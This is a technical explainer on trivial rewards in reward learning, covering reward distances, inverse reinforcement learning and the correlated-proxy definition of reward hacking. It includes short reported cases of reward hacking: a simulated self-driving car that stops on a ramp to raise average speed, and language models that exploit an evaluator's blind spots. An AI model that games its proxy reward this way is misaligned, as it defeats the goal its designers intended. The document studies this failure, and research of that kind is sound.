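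The exact figure is partly a convention. The standard version puts a trivial reward 0.5 from the true reward, the same distance as a non-trivial reward whose canonical form is at a 60-degree angle to the true reward's. A perpendicular reward is farther away. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also allow a version that measures the angle itself. They set the angle to a zero reward at 90 degrees, so trivial and perpendicular rewards are equally far from the true reward.

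Every version of the distance jumps at zero. Multiplying a reward by 0.001 or by a millionth leaves it at distance 0 from the original, but multiplying it by 0 puts it at distance 0.5. The distance therefore doesn't show when a reward has become too small to learn from. The jump also causes problems when researchers estimate a reward from samples. A small error in the estimate of a trivial reward would make its canonical form nonzero, and normalising would then enlarge the error to full length and point it in an arbitrary direction.

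### The worst-case regret test

A trivial reward must be some distance away from every non-trivial one if the distance is to limit how much true reward an agent can lose. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Here R₁ is the true reward and R₂ is the proxy. The left side is the true reward the agent loses by moving from π₁ to π₂, a change that does not lower the proxy. The bracket on the right is the gap between the best and worst policies under the true reward. The worst-case regret is the largest possible loss as a share of this gap.

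The condition on the proxy is J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), which allows ties, whereas hackability requires J₂(π₂) > J₂(π₁). A trivial proxy gives every policy the same value, so it never meets the strict inequality and is unhackable. But every change of policy meets the condition that allows ties, including the change from the best policy to the worst under the true reward. The worst-case regret of a trivial proxy is therefore 100% for every non-trivial true reward. The last column of the cleaning robot's table shows the same kind of loss for deterministic policies, without dividing by the range.

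The next table applies both tests to the true reward [0 3; 2 1] in the two-state environment, with all stochastic policies allowed.

| Proxy | Ranking test | Standard STARC distance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0 4; 0 0] | Unhackable, equivalent | 0 | 0% |
| [0 3; 1 1] | Hackable | 0.11 | 21% |
| [0 0; 4 0] | Hackable | 0.41 | 75% |
| [0 1; −2 −1] | Unhackable, trivial | 0.50 | 100% |
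| [0 −3; −2 −1] | Hackable | 1 | 100% |

The proxy [0 0; 4 0] rewards the agent for moving from state 1 to state 0, while the true reward effectively favors the opposite move. The agent can lose the most true reward when it starts from a policy whose visit counts are halfway between those of All-1 and Switch. This policy earns 2 under the proxy and 4 under the true reward. All-0 also earns 2 under the proxy but only 1 under the true reward, so the agent can lose 3 of the 4 units that separate the best and worst policies. Under the trivial proxy, it can go from Switch to Stay and lose all 4.

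Under a sound distance, a trivial proxy can't be close to a non-trivial true reward. The regret is the full range, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ U · d, and d must be at least 1/U. For the standard version, where d = 0.5, U must be at least 2. The bound also makes the jump at zero unavoidable. If positive scaling doesn't affect a sound distance, a non-trivial reward stays at distance 0 from its original as it shrinks, then jumps to at least 1/U when it vanishes.

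Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that all STARC distances are sound and complete, where completeness means that a large distance guarantees a large worst-case regret. The completeness proof uses two policies that tie under the proxy and differ under the true reward. For non-trivial rewards, the angle between the two canonical forms determines how far apart such policies can be. A trivial proxy has no angle, so the proof treats it separately, using the fact that its regret is the full range. The definition of completeness also needs a special clause for the case where both rewards are trivial. The range of the true reward is then zero, so the inequality would hold for any distance, and the clause requires the distance to be zero.

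Any two distances that are both sound and complete differ by at most a constant factor in each direction, so the STARC distances are essentially the only ones that track worst-case regret. But they do not order proxies perfectly by regret. In the table, the trivial proxy and the exact opposite of the true reward both have 100% regret, but their distances are 0.5 and 1.

The distance is arguably the better guide here. An agent that trains successfully on the opposite reward will end up at the worst policies, whereas a trivial reward doesn't push the agent toward any policy. Picking one of the four deterministic policies at random gives an average true reward of 2.5, compared with 1 for the worst and 5 for the best. Worst-case regret is the same whether the agent drifts from the best policy to the worst or training pushes it there. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues describe their definition of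 regret as fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

Unlike a distance, the regret test also depends on which reward is the true one. If the true reward is trivial and the proxy isn't, every policy has the same true return, so the regret is zero, but the distance is still 0.5.

### The earlier EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first distance of this kind in 2020, under the name Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its canonical form is

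C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn from fixed distributions, independently of the environment. If the reward is shaped, the first two terms in the bracket cancel the potentials of s′ and s, and the last cancels any constant that remains. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions.

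The canonical form of a pure shaping reward is zero on every transition, so its standard deviation is also zero. A correlation divides by the standard deviation of each reward (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*), so here it is 0/0 and the EPIC distance is undefined. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues describe a general class of EPIC-like distances that use lengths instead of correlations, and add the same exception for zero as in STARC.

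Gleave and colleagues did address the zero reward in another distance, which they built as a baseline. It measures how close shaping and rescaling can bring the first reward to the second, and divides this by how close they can bring a zero reward. If the second reward is equivalent to zero, this is again 0/0, and they set the distance to 0 because all policies are optimal for such a reward. Their reasoning matches the ranking test, in which a trivial reward agrees with every other reward. If the trivial reward comes first and the other reward is non-trivial, the formula gives 1, so the same pair of rewards can be at either end of the scale depending on their order.

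EPIC and STARC differ more deeply on rewards that are trivial only because of the environment. The robot's point for each sunny day has a nonzero EPIC canonical form, which depends on whether the next day is sunny. EPIC therefore treats the reward as informative, although every policy earns the same. It does so because it is meant to compare rewards that people may later use in an unfamiliar environment, where an agent might affect the weather. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that no distance that ignores the environment can guarantee a minimum regret, because regret is zero for every pair of rewards in an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does.

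EPIC bounds the regret between optimal policies, but the bound is proportional to the length of the true reward. Shaping can make this length huge without changing the gap between the best and worst policies. If we raise the potential of state 1 from 2 to 2,000 and add the resulting shaping to [0 3; 2 1], the length grows from 3.74 to about 2,450, while the gap remains 4. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues therefore measure regret relative to the gap, and they prove that by this standard EPIC is not sound in any environment. Their proof takes two very small rewards that are exact opposites and adds to both a large component that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, such as a bonus for a transition that can never happen. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is then close to zero, but an agent that optimises one instead of the other can lose the full range of true reward.

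EPIC can also distinguish between rewards that always rank policies the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 if action a₁ in state s₁ leads back to s₁ and 0.1 if it leads to s₂, and another swaps these values. In any environment where a₁ can lead to either state, both give a positive expected reward for taking a₁ in s₁, so they rank all policies identically, but their EPIC distance is greater than zero.

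*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out a related problem with EPIC, whose canonical form uses a learned reward's values on transitions unlike those in the training data, where they may be inaccurate. The paper's alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses the environment's transition probabilities in the canonical form. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that impossible transitions can still affect DARD. In their counterexample, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition, but on impossible ones the first is positive for action a₁ and the second for action a₂. Both rewards are trivial, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

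### How well the distances predict lost reward

To see how much these differences matter in practice, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They calculated how strongly each distance correlated with regret, measured as the average loss from using the best policy for one reward when the other is the true one. With Euclidean lengths, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance with a fixed random policy.

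The experiment covered 223 combinations of canonical form, normalisation and distance, so it also indicates how much each step contributes. Omitting only the canonical form lowered the correlation from 0.856 to 0.618, and omitting normalisation lowered it to 0.146. The choice of length measure also mattered. Sums of absolute values raised the STARC figure to 0.873, and one unfavourable combination lowered the EPIC figure to 0.052. The best result, 0.876, came from a variant that removes shaping but does not standardise rewards across possible next states, so it falls outside the formal definition of STARC.

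These results apply to informative rewards. Rewards drawn at random are almost never trivial. The researchers also measured regret only for optimal policies, and every policy is optimal under a trivial reward. When the best and worst policies for a reward earned the same, the researchers replaced the zero in the denominator of the regret with 1, so the regret under that reward was zero.

A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions. Here the researchers had to estimate the distances from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. They compared the true reward with four others:

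| Reward compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The true reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| The true reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The distances are in the expected order, but the first should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because they add up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. This doesn't explain the last estimate, which is too small. Such estimates can rank candidate rewards, but they could not reliably identify a trivial one, whose exact distance on this scale would be 1.

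Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC distance predicts the outcome of training in a maze where a simulated point must get around a wall. One reward learned from labels and another learned from preferences were at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward. Policies trained on them scored about −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies scored about −27 and −31. The researchers also built a reward that differs from the true one only near a false goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was very small when the sampled transitions rarely included the false goal, but the policy trained on it scored about −30.

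Nyanhongo and colleagues (2025) address this dependence on samples. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC needs the average reward over many transitions that such an agent never makes. Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance adds further averages to the canonical form so that the distance works with fewer and less representative samples. In tests that included the game StarCraft II and the medical dataset MIMIC-IV, it was better than the earlier sample-based distances for identifying which rewards came from the same agent.

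They decided against building on STARC because its canonical form requires the expected future reward of a policy. Estimating this can take almost as much computation as training a policy, which comparing rewards directly was supposed to avoid. The objection is strongest in large environments, where a neural network has to approximate the expected reward. But a method that never uses the environment's transition probabilities can't detect a reward that is trivial only because of them, such as giving the robot a point for each sunny day.

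## Inverse reinforcement learning: the zero reward explains any behaviour

In the cases so far, a designer writes the reward down. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from the behaviour of an agent, called the expert, and infers a reward under which that behaviour is optimal. This is useful when people can perform a task but can't say exactly what makes a performance good. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known application in which researchers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the inferred reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

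Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. In terms of visit counts, a reward R qualifies if

Σ R(s, a) · [F_E(s, a) − F(s, a)] ≥ 0

where F_E stands for the expert's visit counts and F for those of any other policy. The zero reward makes the left side 0 for every F, so it qualifies whatever the expert does. So does every other trivial reward, including a shaping reward. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with being the first to notice the problem.

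More data of the same kind doesn't exclude the zero reward, because it only adds inequalities that the zero reward also satisfies. Strict inequalities would exclude it, but would still admit the true reward divided by a billion. They would also exclude the true reward itself if another policy does as well as the expert under it.

If the expert makes mistakes, a perfect fit can require a trivial reward. In the two-state environment, suppose the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.9 in both states and action 0 otherwise. This expert can be optimal only if both actions are equally good in both states, which makes the reward trivial. Under the informative reward [−1 0; −1 1], the expert earns 1.06 and the best policy earns 1.5. A method that only minimises the expert's shortfall from the best policy would choose the zero reward, which reduces the shortfall to 0. The figures for this environment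 are new calculations, again with a discount factor of 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

### An indifferent agent can act as if it had a goal

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much a learner could find out about an agent's reward by watching the agent in many environments, as a psychologist might watch a mouse in different mazes. They assume that the reward depends only on the state. Further experiments can remove some of the ambiguity. For example, a mouse that always takes the shortest path to square x may also like square y a little, and a maze in which x is far away and y is near can reveal this.

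Other ambiguity remains after any number of experiments. The reward can still be rescaled or shifted by a constant, which Amin and Singh regard as harmless, like a choice between dollars and cents. The experiments also can't rule out the zero reward.

One might hope for a method that at least recognises a trivial reward when the agent really has one. Amin and Singh show that this would make the method fail elsewhere:

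1. Suppose a method always returns the zero reward when the agent's true reward is zero.
2. An agent with zero reward may act in any way, so it may do exactly what an agent with some non-trivial reward R would do, in every environment.
3. The method then sees the same behaviour from both agents. It must return zero for the first, so it also returns zero for the second, whose true reward is R.

No method can therefore guarantee correct answers for both trivial and non-trivial rewards. Amin and Singh count a method as successful if it recovers the true reward, up to scale and an added constant, whenever that reward is not constant. If the true reward is constant, and therefore trivial, the method may return anything. The non-triviality requirement here applies to the true reward instead of the proxy, because an agent with a constant reward has no preferences to recover.

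Amin and Singh also give a method that meets this definition to any desired accuracy, if the learner can choose the transition probabilities freely. The learner first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to identify the best and worst. For every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of environments needed grows logarithmically with the number of states. The method always assigns 1 to the best state and 0 to the worst, so it attributes a preference even to a mouse that has none.

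The argument concerns guarantees, so it still allows judgements of probability. An indifferent mouse that tossed a fair coin for each choice would make the same choice ten times in a row with probability 1/512. But this calculation requires an assumption about how indifferent agents behave, which the reward itself doesn't provide.

### Requiring the expert to win by a margin

Ng and Russell's remedy is to choose the reward that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. They add up, over all states, the difference in value between the expert's action and the next best one. They then subtract a penalty, λ times the total size of the rewards, to favour simple rewards. The rewards also need an upper and a lower limit, since doubling them would otherwise double those differences.

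The penalty can bring the zero reward back. Suppose that in the two-state environment the expert always takes action 1, and the reward is a for arriving in state 0 and b for arriving in state 1, both between −1 and 1. In either state, action 1 is better than action 0 by b − a, so the rule maximises

2(b − a) − λ(|a| + |b|)

The best choice is a = −1 and b = 1 when λ is below 2, and a = b = 0 when λ is above 2. Amin and Singh saw the same collapse to zero in their maze experiments when λ reached about 1, and used 0.5 instead.

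Requiring a margin also assumes that the expert is clearly better than the alternatives. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the criticism that such methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount under a single reward. No reward lets the expert who makes mistakes 10% of the time beat every alternative.

Imitating an expert may not require recovering the expert's reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars. A policy that accumulates the same discounted total of each feature as the expert therefore earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. The method may never find the expert's reward, but it produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert.

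### Modelling the expert's randomness

Maximum entropy methods assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the most popular formulation of the problem. The expert then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). Here Q is the value of taking the action and continuing optimally, including future bonuses, and λ now sets the size of the bonus. Better actions are more likely, but no action has probability zero.

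Under a trivial reward, this model predicts that the expert picks all actions equally often, so any other behaviour rules out all trivial rewards. Amin and Singh's argument doesn't apply here because the model assumes that indifferent agents choose uniformly at random. A commuter who has no preference between two routes but always takes the left one out of habit breaks this assumption, and the model would infer a preference for the left.

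Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived all the rewards that fit a policy π under this model:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The function v can assign any number to each state. The last two terms are potential shaping, so all the fitting rewards rank policies identically in the environment where the expert acted. If the model is right, it therefore recovers the whole policy ordering there, whereas assuming an optimal expert identifies only a best policy. But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no amount of data from one expert policy can remove the ambiguity caused by shaping, which matters when someone uses the reward in a different environment.

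For the expert who takes action 1 with probability 0.9, setting λ = 1 and v = 0 gives the reward [−2.30 −0.11; −2.30 −0.11], whose entries are the logarithms of the action probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this solution a "trivial optimum" because it restates the observed behaviour, although it ranks policies and is enough for comparing their values. Adding the condition that some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state singles out one reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes this condition to van der Laan and colleagues (2026). If the known policy is uniform, picking both actions equally often, the reward is [−1.10 1.10; −1.10 1.10].

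An expert who always takes action 1 doesn't fit the model at all, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Human behaviour doesn't fit it exactly either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that most models assume exponential discounting and neutrality towards risk, while people often discount hyperbolically and are sensitive to risk. Learning the model of behaviour from the same data as the reward doesn't easily solve this. The paper cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning both together always admits degenerate solutions if the learning algorithm favours the simplest combination of model and reward.

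### Changing the environment or the discount factor

Suppose the expert's true reward in the two-state environment is [0 1; −0.75 0], which gives 1 for moving from state 0 to state 1 and −0.75 for moving back. With a discount factor of 0.5, the expert always takes action 1, because the reward for returning to state 1 is discounted to 0.5, which doesn't make up for the 0.75 lost by leaving. It would behave the same way if it were rewarded simply for being in state 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for returning is discounted only to 0.9, so the expert keeps switching between the states. Observing the expert at both discount factors rules out a reward simply for being in state 1, but the zero reward still fits both behaviours.

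If the experts follow the entropy model, two such observations can be enough. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the experts under two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, identifies the reward up to an added constant, provided that constants are the only shaping ambiguities the two cases share. The two-state environment meets this condition for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. The environment where a robot gets a point for each sunny day doesn't, because the robot can't affect the weather and so acts the same way at every discount factor.

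This remedy assumes that the same reward drives the behaviour in both cases, and that the learner can find or create suitable cases. Amin and Singh tested a limited version, in which the learner could only place walls in a 10 × 10 maze. The reward was 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 on the rest. With a single maze, the estimated reward was off by more than 5 on at least one square, even with the best maze and penalty they tried. After 25 mazes chosen to be informative, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random.

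### Maximising the gap to a poor policy

The last remedy needs only one environment and no model of the expert's randomness. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimate the expert's visit counts from recorded behaviour and use linear inequalities to describe all rewards between −1 and 1 under which the expert is close to optimal. The zero reward is always among them, so they choose a policy that is probably poor, such as the uniform policy, and select the reward that maximises the gap between the expert's value and that policy's value. This is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently.

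In the two-state environment, let the expert always take action 1. Its visit counts are 0.5 for action 1 in state 0 and 1.5 for action 1 in state 1, while the uniform policy has 0.5 for each of the four pairs. The gap is therefore

R(1, 1) − 0.5 R(0, 0) − 0.5 R(1, 0)

The gap is at most 2, which it reaches when action 0 has a reward of −1 in both states and action 1 has a reward of 1 in state 1. The reward for action 1 in state 0 does not affect the gap, because both policies take that action equally often. The expert, All-1, is optimal under every reward in the table.

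| Reward | All-0 | Stay | Switch | All-1 | Uniform | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0 0; 0 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [0 0.5; −1 −0.5], pure shaping | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| [0 1; −0.75 0] | −0.375 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| [−1 −1; −1 1] | −2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| [−1 0; −1 1] | −2 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| [−1 1; −1 1] | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Every trivial reward has a gap of 0, so the programme avoids all of them if any reward with a positive gap fits the expert. But if the comparison policy had the same visit counts as the expert, every gap would be 0 and the programme could return the zero reward again.

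Kim, Zhang and colleagues allow the expert to be slightly suboptimal, and warn that limiting this suboptimality too strictly can lead to trivial solutions, as with the expert who makes mistakes. The same thing happens when people contradict each other in comparing pairs of behaviours, because a zero reward is consistent with every comparison. The version of the method for recorded data also assigns zero reward to anything the expert never does. In the example, this sets both rewards for action 0 to zero and halves the largest gap.

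### Informative but wrong

The programme selects an informative reward, but not necessarily the true one. If the true reward is [0 1; −0.75 0], its gap is only 0.375, so the programme does not select it. Suppose the programme returns [−1 0; −1 1] instead. This ranks Stay above Switch, while the true reward ranks Switch above Stay, so the pair is hackable. Another solver might return [−1 1; −1 1], which has the same gap as [−1 0; −1 1] but ties Stay with Switch, avoiding the reversal among the deterministic policies.

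The error is harmless while the agent copies the expert in the same environment, because All-1 is optimal under each of these rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent trained on [−1 0; −1 1] would still choose All-1, which earns a true reward of 0.5, although Switch would earn 1.25. The programme also returns a reward with a gap of 2 if the expert is indifferent and takes action 1 out of habit.

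Recent papers propose other ways to choose among the rewards that fit. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) averages them. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the true reward has a simple structure, such as having mostly zero entries. This can identify the reward if the assumption is true, but behaviour in one environment can't confirm the assumption.

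*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear programme to several imperfect experts. It requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. This excludes the zero reward but not a constant one, so the method still maximises the gap to a poor policy. Each expert has a limit on how far it may be from optimal, and the reward must satisfy every limit.

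They tested the method with a small language model that learned to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each of up to five experts could use one calculation tool correctly and made wrong calls to the others. The scores learned with their method favoured a correct answer over a nearly correct one 70.2% of the time on average. Scores from a maximum entropy method did so 32.3% of the time, below the 50% that a constant reward would achieve, because that method gave high scores to what the experts did often, including their mistakes.

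## Traffic control: requiring a proxy to correlate with the true reward

Designers usually choose a proxy by picturing typical behaviour and picking a quantity that rises when things go well. They rarely check how the proxy ranks every possible policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this way of choosing proxies.

Their main example is a simulated highway that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had also used. A few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and some cars must merge from an on-ramp. The true reward is the negative of the average commute time, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Under ordinary driving the two rise together, because smooth traffic raises speeds and shortens commutes. But when the researchers trained the self-driving cars on average speed, a car on the ramp stopped and never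 merged. Average speed rose because the highway traffic no longer had to make room for merging cars, but the commutes of the cars stuck on the ramp grew without limit.

Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so speed stopped correlating with commute time in a situation the designer had no reason to expect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models. Early in training, a higher proxy reward correlates with better answers, but strong optimisation pushes the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

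### Judging a proxy by a base policy

Average speed is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but so is almost any other proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore consider unhackability too restrictive. They summarise the 2022 result as saying that a proxy is unhackable only if it is "equivalent to the true reward up to scaling". This omits trivial proxies and those that differ from the true reward by potential shaping, both of which the theorem also allows. Neither helps a designer much, so the objection stands. However, trivial rewards also cause a problem for the new definition.

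Laidlaw and colleagues want a definition of reward hacking that separates reasonable proxies from rewards that were never good proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. They also want it to set a level of true reward below which a result counts as hacking, because a mediocre result isn't necessarily a hacked one. They use a base policy for both purposes. In the traffic example, this policy imitates a standard model of human driving.

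- **Correlated proxy.** Over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r greater than 0.
- **Reward hacking.** A policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this is true of at least one of its optimal policies.

The correlation is the usual one from statistics:

r = E[ (R̃ − m̃)/σ̃ · (R − m)/σ ]

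Here R is the true reward and R̃ the proxy, m and m̃ are their averages under the base policy, and σ and σ̃ are their standard deviations. Each state-action pair counts in proportion to how often the base policy visits it, so the two rewards can differ by any amount on pairs it never visits.

The cleaning robot shows how much more permissive this definition is. Suppose the base policy cleans each room with probability 0.5, which earns 1.5 under the true reward [1, 1, 1]. The proxy [1, 1, 0] has a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward. Its optimal policies all clean the attic and the bedroom, so they earn a true reward of at least 2, more than the base policy. The proxy is therefore not hackable in the new sense, although it reverses some rankings once the robot can randomise. The proxy [1, 0, 0] has a correlation of 0.58 and is hackable, because cleaning only the attic is optimal under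 the proxy but earns a true reward of 1, less than the base policy. (The figures for the robot and the two-state environment in this section are new calculations.)

If a proxy is hackable in the new sense, it is usually hackable in the old sense too. Its optimal policy does worse than the base policy under the true reward and at least as well under the proxy. Unless the two policies tie under the proxy, the proxy and the true reward rank them in opposite orders.

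The correlation requirement excludes the negated true reward, which has a correlation of −1. It also excludes a constant proxy, whose standard deviation of 0 leaves the correlation undefined. Neither counts as a proxy, so the question of hacking doesn't arise. But the requirement doesn't replace a separate non-triviality condition. Among trivial rewards, it excludes only those that are constant over the pairs the base policy visits, and most trivial rewards are not constant.

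The definition can also fail when the base policy's actions vary too little. In the two-state environment, suppose the true reward is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. If the base policy always takes action 1, the true reward is constant, so its correlation with any proxy is undefined.

### A correlated reward that ranks nothing

Now suppose the base policy in the two-state environment picks both actions equally often. It visits all four state-action pairs equally, so each has a weight of 1/4. The proxy is the trivial shaping reward [0 1; −2 −1].

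| State | Action | True reward | Deviation from average | Proxy | Deviation from average | Product of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The products average 0.25, and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1.12, so the correlation is 0.25/(0.5 × 1.12), or about 0.45. This trivial reward therefore qualifies as a correlated proxy.

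The proxy correlates with the true reward because both give 1 more for action 1 than for action 0 in either state. However, action 1 leads to state 1, where the proxy is 2 lower than in the other state whatever the agent does next. With a discount factor of 0.5, this later loss cancels the gain. The correlation is computed over individual state-action pairs, so it does not account for action 1 leading to the loss.

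A larger discount factor makes the problem worse. With discount factor γ, the shaping reward with the same potentials has a correlation of γ/√(1 + γ²) with the true reward. This is 0.67 when γ = 0.9 and approaches 0.71 as γ approaches 1.

Every policy is optimal for the shaping reward, including All-0, which always takes action 0 and earns a true reward of 0. The base policy earns 1, so the proxy is hackable under the new definition. Under the old definition it is unhackable, like every trivial reward. The new definition is more useful as a warning, since the proxy does not prevent the agent from drifting to All-0. Calling this hacking stretches the term, though, because the agent has nothing to exploit. More generally, a trivial reward that passes the correlation test is hackable unless the base policy is the worst policy available.

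The test can also reject a perfect proxy. Adding a different shaping reward to the true reward gives the equivalent reward [0 −1; 4 3]. Its correlation with the true reward is −0.24, so it does not count as a proxy.

The same gap exists in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action that ends the process. A reward that depends only on the prompt is then trivial, because the model's answers don't affect which prompts it receives. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the base policy is equally likely to give a good or a poor answer to each. The true rewards are 3 and 2 for the easy prompt, and 1 and 0 for the hard one. A reward model that gives every answer 2.5 on the easy prompt and 0.5 on the hard one has a correlation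 of 0.89 with the true reward, but it never ranks one answer to a prompt above another.

Such a reward model could also look accurate in ordinary tests. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. In the prompt example, the error is a fifth of the variance, so the correlation is at least 0.8, but this doesn't ensure that the learned reward is any use for training.

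One remedy is to remove the shaping before computing the correlation, as the STARC distances do. This would rule out trivial rewards in the same way as constant rewards, and [0 −1; 4 3] would have a correlation of 1 with the true reward. But removing the shaping requires the environment's transition probabilities, which a designer may not know in a task as complex as traffic control.

### A lower bound on the true reward

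The definition suggests a way to avoid hacking. If the correlation holds where the base policy goes, the agent should raise the proxy without straying too far from there. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the visit counts of the two policies, after scaling the counts to add up to 1:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

Here μ(s, a) is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends on a state-action pair, and μ_base(s, a) is the base policy's share. The divergence is zero when the shares are the same, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does.

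Let G be the gain in true value over the base policy, and G̃ the gain in proxy value, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Values here are also scaled by 1 − γ, to match the visit shares. For any policy that avoids pairs the base policy never visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G ≥ (1/r) · [ G̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder:

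1. Standardise both rewards, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy.
2. Subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy.
3. Moving to the new policy can change the average of the remainder by at most its standard deviation times √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
4. This change equals G̃ − rG, so G̃ − rG is at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

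For a trivial proxy, G̃ is always 0, so the bound is never positive. The table shows the bound for the shaping reward [0 1; −2 −1], with the uniform base policy and a true reward of 1 for action 1.

| Policy | χ² divergence | Actual gain G | Lower bound on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (base) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All-0 | 1.5 | −1 | −2.45 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Switch | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| All-1 | 1.5 | 1 | −2.45 |

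The bound is the same for All-0 and All-1, although one is the worst policy and the other the best. An agent that maximises the bound stays with the base policy. It avoids hacking but learns nothing, and only the penalty for leaving the base policy keeps it from drifting.

The bound can be positive when the proxy is informative. The proxy [0 1; 0 0.5] undervalues action 1 in state 1 but has a correlation of 0.90 with the true reward. For All-1, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.09 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1. A positive bound requires a non-trivial proxy because the proxy must rank the new policy above the base policy.

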